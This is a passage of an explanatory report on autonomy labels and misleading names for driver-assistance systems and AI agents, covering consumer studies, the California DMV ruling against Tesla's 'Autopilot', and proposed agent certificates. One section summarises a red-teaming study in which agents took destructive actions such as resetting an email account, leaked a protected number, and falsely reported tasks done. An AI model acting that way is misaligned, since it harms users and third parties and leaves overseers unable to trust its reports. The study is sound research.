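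The display seemed to help most with a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Czupi and Shi suggest that people find it counterintuitive to let go of the wheel and still be responsible for driving. Many owners of Super Cruise, a system of this kind, said they were comfortable not watching the road, so drivers using hands-free systems may most need a reminder.

The study was small and made the task fairly easy. All participants had just read BASt's explanation of the three roles, and they answered questions straight after each video. More than half of the group with reminders said they had used them to answer, yet more than a quarter of that group's answers about their own role were wrong. The marketing names were also in English, while the descriptive ones were in German, the participants' own language. Because the names and the reminders changed together, the study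 cannot show whether a descriptive name would help without a sentence to explain it.

### Traffic lights for AI products

Some labels rate a product's quality instead of describing the user's role. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people how much they trusted invented smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one that rated the product's data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. Trust rose and anxiety fell as the rating improved. Labels in words produced more trust than labels with a traffic-light symbol, but people were willing to pay a larger premium for a better rating when it was shown as a symbol.

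In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed more realistic advertisements to 100 people in Germany and Austria. A green, yellow or red light summed up how well each product met seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI. A better rating again increased trust, and it also made people more willing to use the product. Slogans such as "Listens. Thinks things through." had no effect on trust, with or without a label. A slogan is more like a product name than a rating is, so this is some evidence that vague wording matters less than an explicit claim about quality.

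In both experiments, people trusted unlabelled products about as much as products with the middle rating. Participants in the 2025 experiment rated the unlabelled products before seeing any labels, so they might have chosen moderate answers because they had nothing to compare the products with. But the pattern was the same in the 2026 experiment, which mixed labelled and unlabelled products. Average trust in unlabelled products was only about 2.5 out of 5.

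This creates a problem for voluntary labelling. Suppose that of ten products, three would earn a green light, three a yellow one and four a red one, and each seller can decide whether to display it. Sellers gain by showing a green light and lose by showing a red one, while a yellow light makes little difference. If only the green lights appear, shoppers can identify the best products, but they trust the seven unlabelled ones as if they were all yellow, which is too much trust for the four that are red.

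Pfeuffer therefore argues for compulsory labels with several levels. If products could only have or lack a certificate, people could not tell whether an uncertified product had failed the test or never been tested. Shoppers in a real market might learn to suspect sellers who hide their ratings, but participants in the experiments had no reason to, because the researcher had decided which products would have a label.

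Compulsory labels help only if the ratings are right. In the 2026 experiment, Pfeuffer assigned ratings to products at random, without assessing the products, so although people believed the labels, the results don't show that the labels made their trust more accurate. An undeserved green light would presumably have increased trust just as much.

A good rating could also weaken supervision if people assume it covers more than it does. The labels in the 2025 experiment covered only data security and privacy, but a product that protects its users' data can still order the wrong groceries. Someone who trusts it more because of its privacy rating might stop checking the orders. Pfeuffer did not test this, as participants never used the products.

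The 2026 labels also had the strongest effect on people who already trusted AI more or considered themselves knowledgeable about it. A label might therefore help people who know less about AI the least, even though they need it most because they have fewer other ways to judge a product.

### The false-boundary argument

Critics of autonomy levels say that they can make different systems look alike. Their argument, put together from several sources, is that a single level covers systems that need different kinds of supervision, that a product's level changes with its settings and task, and that users read the level as a safety rating. If all three claims are true, people will supervise according to the level instead of what the system is doing.

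Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that Level 2 covers too much. A Level 2 car may only keep its lane and speed on a highway, or it may also turn at junctions and use exit ramps. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) proposes calling the more capable kind "Level 2+", a term that SAE International does not allow, and regulating it like Level 3.

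The driver's duty is the same in both cars but much harder to carry out in the one that turns. If that car pulls out in front of oncoming traffic, the driver has to recognize the mistake and brake when the car is already moving. Car makers also differ in how much they help the driver. Koopman points out that SAE's standard does not require them to stop a system from working on roads it was not designed for. Scales for AI agents have the same problem. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same autonomy rating to a program that plays Go and a language model that can operate a computer.

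The best-known objection to giving a whole product one level comes from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board reviewed many studies of autonomy levels that the military had paid for, and its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended abandoning the levels. A system can be at more than one level at the same moment, because a mission involves several functions at once and a person may control some while the computer handles others. For example, a drone might hold its course by itself while a person decides what to photograph. The division of work can also change between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing.

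*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) adds that autonomy mixes two different qualities. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other, so it isn't always clear which of two machines belongs higher on a single scale. The early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them, because a mistake would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they call it over-trust when people give a machine more freedom than it can handle.

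However, a product that changes autonomy level is a problem mainly for fixed labels, such as those printed on a box. An on-screen label could change whenever the user selects another mode. SAE International already assigns levels to the feature in use rather than to the car, and a coding agent could likewise display its current level. A system that does several jobs at once would need several labels, which would be more accurate but harder to read.

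Koopman also worries that people mistake the levels for a measure of safety or progress. SAE's standard, J3016, is not a safety standard. According to *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), a car that meets only the standard's minimum requirements for Level 2 or Level 3 is unlikely to be safe. Yet car makers talk of climbing from Level 2 to Level 3 and then Level 4. An essay in *Technology and Society* warns that a scheme that points in one direction, whether or not the destination is desirable, makes a poor roadmap.

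There is much less evidence that ordinary users make this mistake. Seppelt and colleagues asked people about their duties, not about how safe each level seemed. Pfeuffer found that people trust products with higher ratings, but a green light is meant to signal quality, whereas neither end of an autonomy scale is obviously better. A buyer might think a Level 4 agent is better than a Level 2 agent because it can do more, or more dangerous because nobody is watching it.

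The military criticism also concerns levels used to guide design rather than to inform users. The Defense Science Board objected that levels made designers concentrate on the computer instead of on how people and computers work together. It based this objection on a review of studies and military experience, not on an experiment in which people saw a level and then supervised badly. Bradshaw and colleagues rely heavily on the Board's report, so their article does not independently support it. Both give good reasons not to plan a machine's development by moving it up a scale, but neither shows that a label would mislead the machine's user.

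### Can a level assign responsibility?

Defenders of the SAE levels are only partly right that engineers created them for their own work and that it is therefore unfair to judge them as consumer labels. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) describes the levels as "technical rather than legal", but the purposes that SAE International gave for the 2018 edition of the standard include clarifying the driver's role and helping lawmakers decide which systems a rule covers. SAE International says the 2021 edition also aims to be useful to the media and in public discussion. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes how the standard began as a technical vocabulary and later gave more recognition to people's roles.

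A better reply is that responsibility needs a clear boundary even if technology develops gradually. The Defense Science Board calls autonomy a continuum, from complete human control to distant supervision. But a driver needs a definite answer about whether to watch the road, and the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 provides one. That boundary is useful as long as drivers on each side know their job, even if it doesn't separate good cars from bad ones.

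One of Koopman's two objections to this defence is that companies testing more advanced automation on public roads can call it Level 2 because a person is sitting behind the wheel, and so try to avoid stricter rules. Koopman's Streetsblog article *We’re Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* calls this the "level two loophole". Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that, under US guidance from 2016, manufacturers determined the levels of their own systems, though NHTSA would review them and say if it disagreed.

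The other objection is that a level can assign a duty that people cannot perform. As a car improves, its driver has less to do and finds it harder to stay alert, but at Level 2 the driver remains responsible for every mistake. Koopman argues that blaming drivers will not turn them into superhuman supervisors. If so, the Level 2 label may correctly identify who is responsible but do little to prevent crashes.

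Koopman also thinks that the levels are too complicated for the public. The Streetsblog article criticizes a J.D. Power survey that tested whether drivers could define a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle". The survey counted a description of Level 4 as correct, but SAE's standard rejects the term "self-driving" and rules out calling a Level 4 feature "fully automated". The survey's designers included specialists in vehicle technology and consumer education, and Koopman asks what hope the average consumer has of applying the standard correctly if they could not.

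But Koopman does not want to abolish labels. *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2021) proposes modes based on what the person in the car is responsible for. BASt's three roles follow the same principle. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a label should describe the person's job or the machine's abilities.

Supporters of levels for AI agents make a similar case about responsibility. Jim Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, proposes six levels modelled on SAE's in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026). Companies could use them to decide who must authorize an agent and how often to review it. For instance, a business manager might approve an agent that asks before every action, while an executive would have to accept the risk of one that works with little supervision.

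Reavis supports the proposal by claiming that regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers all understand the SAE levels. Seppelt and colleagues' survey contradicts this for consumers. The claim is more plausible for specialists, who can learn or look up the definitions. Reavis also concedes that autonomy alone does not determine risk, and that one system might need different levels for different actions. A company's security staff could use such a scheme much more easily than a customer who sees a number on a website.

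### Level 2 judgement with Level 4 powers

*Agents of Chaos*, a study from early 2026, shows how misleading it could be to describe an AI agent with one number. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using and trying to break agents that ran on OpenClaw. The agents had email accounts, access to a chat service and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual computers.

The researchers rated the agents only L2 on Mirsky's scale because the agents did not reliably recognize their own limits, as several failures showed. An agent called Ash tried to delete an email containing a secret for someone who was not its owner. It had no tool for deleting the email, so it reset the whole email account and reported success, but the secret was still recoverable. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number, then disclosed it by forwarding the entire email conversation. Agents also turned brief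 requests into background processes that would run indefinitely, and reported that the job was done.

These agents could install software, run any command and change their own instructions. *Agents of Chaos* describes them as taking actions suited to Mirsky's L4 with only L2 understanding. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, the agents had much more self-directedness than self-sufficiency. Users need to know about both, but "L2" describes only the agents' poor judgement.

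An L2 rating on this scale can mean that the agent won't call for help when it should, so the user has to watch it more closely. But a user could easily read the level as a measure of independence and expect an L2 agent to need less watching than an L4 agent. If an update made an L3 agent worse at noticing its own mistakes, its rating would drop to L2, and a user who took this as a sign of lower risk would watch the agent less when it needed more supervision.

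The study does not show that real users would make this mistake, because nobody in it used the rating as a label. It also cannot show how often such failures occur, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and report the most revealing cases. The agents acted less independently than their permissions allowed, since they usually asked for instructions and people started most of their actions. Still, the study does show that an agent can combine broad powers with poor judgement, so no single level describes it well.

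### A number or a description of the job?

*Agents of Chaos* recommends that the people who build and deploy agents explain what human oversight exists, what it can and cannot achieve, and which failures remain. A label could do this in a few lines. The table compares a possible label for the online shop's coding agent with the agent's rating on Feng and colleagues' scale. The wording in the last column is invented.

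| What the user needs to know | "Level 4" | A descriptive label |
|---|---|---|
| What do I have to do? | Approve some actions, but the number does not specify which | Review and approve every deployment. Nobody else checks the edits. |
| What can the agent do without asking? | Most of the work | Edit any file in the repository and run tests. It cannot deploy without approval. |
| How is it likely to fail? | No information | It may pass a test but break something else. It does not ask for help when a task is too hard. |

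Pfeuffer's experiments suggest that people take in a simple rating quickly. A number is also easier to compare between products or write into a contract. But a user who sees only "Level 4" has to know which scale the seller used and remember its definitions.

Some evidence, mostly from cars, supports each part of the descriptive label. Czupi and Shi's reminders, together with clearer names, helped people understand their duty. Their display did not significantly improve knowledge of permitted activities, perhaps because it did not list those activities. In the AAA Foundation's experiment, many drivers who knew their duty still overestimated what the car could detect, so a label that covered only the duty would not have corrected them.

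Information about likely failures could also make each check more effective. A programmer who knows that the agent sometimes passes tests by breaking something else can look for that problem instead of reading every line with equal care. If this raised the chance that a check finds an error (*d* in the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile) from 20% to 40%, each check would prevent twice as much loss.

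The descriptive label also has drawbacks. People may skip several lines of text, or forget limitations they have read about but never encountered. Koopman argues that the public should be able to understand a scheme from a single picture, which would be hard to do with a list of failures. An update can change how an agent fails. Sellers also have little reason to advertise their agents' worst mistakes.

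The two kinds of label could serve different people. A company's security team might use a level to decide who must authorize an agent, while the programmer sees a short description on the screen. The program could generate part of this description from its settings, such as which mode is on and which actions need approval. When the programmer switches to Autopilot in Visual Studio Code, for example, the line about approvals could change to "Nobody will approve commands before they run". A person would still need to test the agent and keep the list of likely failures up to date.

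### Have labels reduced misuse?

None of the studies reviewed here shows that a standard label reduced misuse. Seppelt and colleagues tested what people understood, as did Czupi and Shi. Pfeuffer asked people what they trusted, would use and would pay for. No participants in these studies drove a car or used the product, so they could not have misused it.

The AAA Foundation's experiment comes closest, but it tested whole training sessions instead of a standard label, and taking both hands off the wheel was not misuse in that car. Czupi and Shi planned to use their displays in a study on real roads to try out a new way of measuring whether drivers know which mode is on and what it requires of them. That is different from counting how often drivers fail to act on that knowledge.

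Better understanding may not change what people do, and a descriptive label could even make supervision worse when it is accurate and users understand it. A programmer who reads that the agent cannot deploy without approval might check its edits less carefully during the day, expecting to catch any mistakes at the approval step. If the programmer then approves the deployment out of habit, those mistakes could go unnoticed.

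## What have regulators done about misleading names?

Regulators have done much more about the names of driving systems than about the names of AI agents. The longest case, brought by California against Tesla, ended with the company dropping the word "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state.

### How California made Tesla drop "Autopilot"

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, and can suspend their licences for misleading advertising. It began investigating Tesla in 2021 and filed formal accusations in November 2023. The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a paid system that also handles city streets, but the driver still has to supervise it. The DMV also objected to a sentence Tesla had used since May 2021, which described a system designed to make trips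 "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

Tesla replied in December 2023 that the DMV had known about the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016, and had implicitly approved both by doing nothing. It also said the accusations violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). US law gives misleading advertising little protection, so the free-speech argument depends on whether the names mislead people.

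Tesla's lawyers argued in June 2024 that the company had told drivers in numerous disclosures to supervise the cars, and that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that the judge sided with the DMV's lawyer, who wanted to present evidence before any decision to dismiss the case.

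The argument about future updates is awkward for Tesla because, if the name described a future product, it was no guide to using the car a customer had just bought. The disclosures were a better guide, but people who have heard only the name, like the respondents in Teoh's telephone survey, have not read them.

An administrative law judge, who decides disputes between state agencies and the companies they regulate, heard the case over five days in July 2025 and proposed a decision in November. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* quotes the judge as saying that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers. The judge was harsher about "Full Self-Driving", calling it "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

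"Autopilot" is ambiguous, since a driver who knows how aircraft work could understand it more or less correctly, but no ordinary reading of "Full Self-Driving" fits a car that needs constant supervision. Most AI product names are ambiguous in the same way as "Autopilot", so the finding on that name is more relevant to them.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturer licence suspension, so that suspension will not take effect. It said it would suspend the dealer licence unless Tesla dealt with its use of "autopilot" within 60 days.

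Tesla met the deadline. On 17 February, the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep both licences.

### Tesla complies, then sues

Four days before that announcement, Tesla sued to overturn the finding. It filed its complaint with the Superior Court of California, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. In the complaint, Tesla says the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused about whether they could safely leave the car to drive itself. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

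Tesla's own evidence weakens this argument. Electrek, which is openly critical of the company, reports that a poll by an expert Tesla hired for the DMV case found that the systems' names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems can do. In Tesla's earlier survey, nearly all German owners said they knew they had to stay in control. Both results could be right, since an owner can know the rule and still overestimate the car, as many drivers did in the AAA Foundation's experiment. But neither survey measured whether anyone supervised less because of a name.

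People who sue Tesla over crashes could still use the finding as evidence, even though the company has changed the names. In February 2026 a federal judge upheld a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash involving Autopilot. A jury's decision about one crash is weak evidence of what most drivers believed, though Electrek treats the verdict as proof that the marketing misled them.

### What did adding "(Supervised)" change?

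The DMV required Tesla to stop using "Autopilot" but let it keep "Full Self-Driving" because Tesla had already replaced "Capability" in that name with "(Supervised)" after the accusations.

The change was enough to satisfy the DMV, and it gave buyers more useful information. "Supervised" describes how to use the car now, whereas "Capability" suggested what it might do one day.

The qualifier "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving". A car that needs constant supervision is not fully self-driving, so a buyer has to decide which part of the name to believe. Tesla still uses "Full Self-Driving" in the United States, although the judge had called the phrase false. People who shorten the name to "FSD" in conversation also drop the qualifier.

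"Supervised" may also be less clear than it looks, because it doesn't specify who has to supervise or how. In the MIT AgeLab survey, people often got the driver's tasks wrong when given the term "Supervised Driving".

### "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe

European officials were less satisfied with the qualifier. Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version of the system in April 2026, but said "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, wanted to legalize Tesla's driver assistance quickly but called the name "somewhat misleading", according to TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology in the UK*.

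In early October 2026 Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, while its US site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops ‘Self-Driving’ Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) explains that Tesla was still seeking approval in other European countries. By November it had formally agreed to change the name in Europe and the UK. TechRadar's headline says Tesla was "forced" to do this, but the article reports that, according to the European Transport Safety Council, Tesla offered to. Regulators who can delay a product's approval may be able to get its name changed without banning it.

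The new name removes the contradiction. It also resembles "Assisted Driving", the term people understood best in the MIT AgeLab survey, although the survey used it for Level 1 cars, which do less of the driving. The survey of Super Cruise owners suggests that even a modest name may not keep drivers attentive once they are used to the system.

### Did drivers behave differently after the names changed?

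No published study seems to have measured how closely drivers supervised a Tesla before and after any of these changes. The changes themselves would make such a study difficult:

| Where and when | Old name | New name | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after November 2023 | Full Self-Driving Capability | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla kept updating the software |
| United States and Canada, January 2026 | Autopilot | None | Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product |
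| Europe and UK, from October 2026 | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla Assisted Driving | Tesla was seeking approval in more countries |

The end of Autopilot is especially hard to interpret because new cars come with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls speed but does not steer. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* reports that owners who want more must pay for FSD, which Tesla now sells only by subscription, at $99 a month. If drivers with only cruise control keep their hands on the wheel more than Autopilot users did, the obvious reason is that the car no longer steers.

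Crash records cannot show whether the name change improved supervision either. In October 2025, well after Tesla had added "(Supervised)", NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.88 million vehicles. It had linked FSD to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. The qualifier did not prevent every failure, but there is no comparable count of what would have happened under the old name. The investigation also focuses on what the cars did, such as running red lights, while a failure of supervision also involves the driver failing to intervene.

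The European change offers a better opportunity to test whether the name affects attention. Researchers could compare how often the same owners looked away from the road in the weeks before and after the change, with US drivers as a comparison group because the system kept its old name there. If attention improved only in Europe, the new name would be a plausible cause, provided Tesla had not also updated the software there. Tesla's cars have cameras that monitor the driver, so the company may already hold suitable data. But existing owners have learned from experience what the car can do, so the study would also need to include people who first encountered the system under its new name.

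### Why did the US class action stall?

California customers are also suing Tesla for false advertising in federal court, but their case depends more on a statement about the cars' hardware than on a name. Starting in October 2016, Tesla said its vehicles had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. The customers say this was untrue and persuaded them to pay extra for software that does not work as promised. Tesla denies their claims.

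In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed thousands of buyers to sue Tesla together. The buyers had to show that the whole group had probably seen the same claim. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, quotes Lin's reasoning that almost everybody who spends thousands of dollars on a package would read Tesla's description of it first. Lin thought videos, news articles and word of mouth were not enough by themselves to show this, so she limited the group to people who bought while the claim was on Tesla's website.

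The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out that order on 16 October 2026. The three judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether Tesla's statements were false, and the lawsuit continues. The drivers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for such cases, as Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports.

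A product's name might raise fewer of these problems. Some buyers may never have read the sentence about hardware, but anyone who ordered a package called Full Self-Driving probably saw the name. Buyers could still have understood the name in different ways or bought the package for other reasons.

The DMV had to show that Tesla's advertising was misleading, but it did not have to work out what each customer had read or lost. This makes regulators better placed than customers to act against a misleading name, but only a court can give customers their money back.

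### Banned words in Britain and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government list words and symbols that businesses may use only for vehicles it has authorized as self-driving. To be authorized, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. Anyone who uses a listed word to sell ordinary driver assistance commits an offence.

The Act also makes it an offence for a business to confuse users about whether a vehicle can drive itself, whatever words it uses. Otherwise, a company could replace a protected word with an equally misleading one. The government consulted on the list of protected words in 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

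A California law in force since 2023 resembles the second British offence. It bans companies from naming or describing partial driving automation in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. A rule like this covers new names as they appear, but sellers cannot be sure in advance which names it allows.

China acted faster. In April 2025, a few weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told car makers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" to advertise driver-assistance systems. It also tightened its control of software updates. If Chinese drivers became more careful afterwards, researchers would struggle to tell whether the cause was the new wording, the other controls or news of the crash.

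All these rules depend on a fairly clear boundary between cars that need a supervisor and cars that do not. AI agents have no such boundary, because the user can often change how much supervision an agent gets by switching modes.

### What may a company call its AI software?

In June 2025 the National Advertising Division, a US industry body that reviews advertising, decided that customers would not necessarily understand the differences between Microsoft's products because the company called them all "Copilot". Its concern was not that the name might make people supervise less. The case involved a chat feature that could not do everything in the same way as the Copilot built into programs such as Word. The Division recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose the feature's limitations. Microsoft disagreed with some of the conclusions but said it would follow the recommendations, which are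 voluntary.

This is a calibration problem, although the Division did not describe it that way. Someone who has learned how reliable one Copilot is may expect the same reliability from another that works differently. Clearer names could help, but they would not establish how much independence the word "copilot" implies.

The Division also examined Microsoft's claim that up to 75% of users said Copilot made them more productive. It found that the supporting study measured what users believed about their productivity, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of their work. Surveys of how carefully people say they supervise AI have the same weakness.

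The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has concentrated on testable claims. It alleged that DoNotPay, which sold an AI service as "the world's first robot lawyer", had never checked whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the final order, issued in 2025, forbids it to make such a claim without evidence. Also in 2025, the FTC objected to Workado's claim that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate, because it was 53% accurate in a test on general text.

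The DoNotPay case shows that a job title can amount to a claim about performance. "Lawyer" implies professional skill, which the FTC could compare with what the service did. "AI employee" is much vaguer, because employees do all sorts of jobs with varying success. A company that sells an "AI accountant" is probably at greater legal risk than one that sells an "AI employee", even if customers check the AI employee's work less.

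None of the rules described here defines "agent" or "autonomous" for the marketing of AI software, although some national or state law might. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but it does not number those levels or require sellers to display them. Visual Studio Code and Kiro can therefore keep using "Autopilot" to mean different things.

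The California finding suggests that a regulator could also object to an ambiguous name for an AI agent, but the regulator would need evidence about how users understand the name. In Visual Studio Code, "Autopilot" correctly suggests that the agent will work without asking. The name is misleading if programmers also conclude that they don't need to check the finished work, and nobody seems to have measured how many draw that conclusion.

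### How would an autonomy certificate work?

Feng and colleagues propose certifying agents instead of restricting words. An independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, on their scale from L1 to L5. Each certificate would apply to one agent with a particular AI model, set of tools and instructions, in a particular environment.

A government agency, a nonprofit or a company could issue the certificates. Feng and colleagues suggest the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as examples. An agent's developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the developer would receive the certificate. Otherwise, the developer could improve the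 agent or the evidence and try again.

Suppose the developer of the online shop's coding agent wants an L4 certificate. Its evidence might include records of the agent stopping for approval before every deployment. The issuer could then test the agent on tasks that give it a reason to deploy without asking, such as an urgent repair while the programmer is away. If the agent always waited for approval, the results would support the claim that L4 is its maximum autonomy level.

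The certificate would lapse when the agent or its environment changed in a way that could affect how the agent involves the user. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can alter a database, which creates new situations where the agent may need approval. The developer would have to reapply, although the issuer could process minor updates faster. The proposal does not set an expiry date, so a certificate for an unchanged agent could remain valid indefinitely.

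This could require many renewals, because developers update coding agents often and programmers connect them to new tools themselves. The developer might not know that a customer had added a tool and made the certificate invalid. An issuer could instead certify a range of approved tools, but it would have to test more combinations.

Another problem is that the certificate states only the maximum level of autonomy, though a product may have several modes. GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code would probably need an L5 certificate because it offers Autopilot, even if a programmer only uses Manual permissions. A certificate for each mode would be more informative, and the program could display the right one when the user switched modes.

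The tests also need work. In the assisted evaluations that Feng and colleagues propose, an agent that succeeds only with a user's advice could be rated L3, even if it would continue without asking when the user offered none. A certificate is supposed to guarantee that the agent will not exceed its level, so the issuer would also have to test whether the agent ever fails to stop. Otherwise, an agent could receive a reassuringly low level simply because it performs poorly.

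Feng and colleagues intend the certificates mainly for developers, auditors and other AI agents, which could read them automatically. They recognize that a lower level does not always mean less risk, since an L4 agent that needs only a quick approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as an L5 agent that does it alone. Some buyers who saw "certified L4" on a website might mistake it for a safety award, and the false-boundary argument would also apply to the label.

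### Should regulators ban words, add qualifiers or certify levels?

A ban is easiest to justify when a name is plainly false, as the California judge found "Full Self-Driving" to be. It is also easy to enforce, because an official only has to read the advertisement. The main objection is that companies can find another word with the same effect. If regulators banned "Autopilot" for coding agents, companies could still use "auto mode", "Full Access" or a new name. The ban would also remove a word that some users understand correctly. The evidence for such a ban comes mostly from cars and mostly concerns what people believe.

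Requiring a qualifier lets companies keep familiar names while telling users what they have to do. But a qualifier that contradicts the name may confuse users, and they may learn nothing from a vague one. "Supervised" would be a poor choice for a coding agent, because it could mean approving each command, reading the finished code or watching the screen. "You must check all changes before release" would be longer but much harder to misunderstand. People could still stop noticing it after a few weeks, as they seem to do with approval prompts.

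Of these measures, only a certificate involves testing what the agent does. That makes it the most expensive, and it could go out of date within days. It would suit a bank or hospital that has staff to read it and can refuse uncertified agents. The cost is harder to justify for individual programmers, since nobody has shown that a certified level would change how they supervise agents.

For most AI agents, the best place to start seems to be a short statement of what the user must do, shown with the name of the mode. The statement is easy to change if it doesn't work, and regulators don't have to agree on one scale of autonomy first. They could reserve bans for names that are false on any ordinary reading.

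Regulators could also require companies to test a name before using it. A company could show the name and its qualifier to a few hundred new users and ask them which actions the agent would take without approval and what they would still need to check. Tesla collected this kind of evidence in a poll that reportedly found a third of buyers at least partly confused, but it presented the poll in a case about names it had already used for years.
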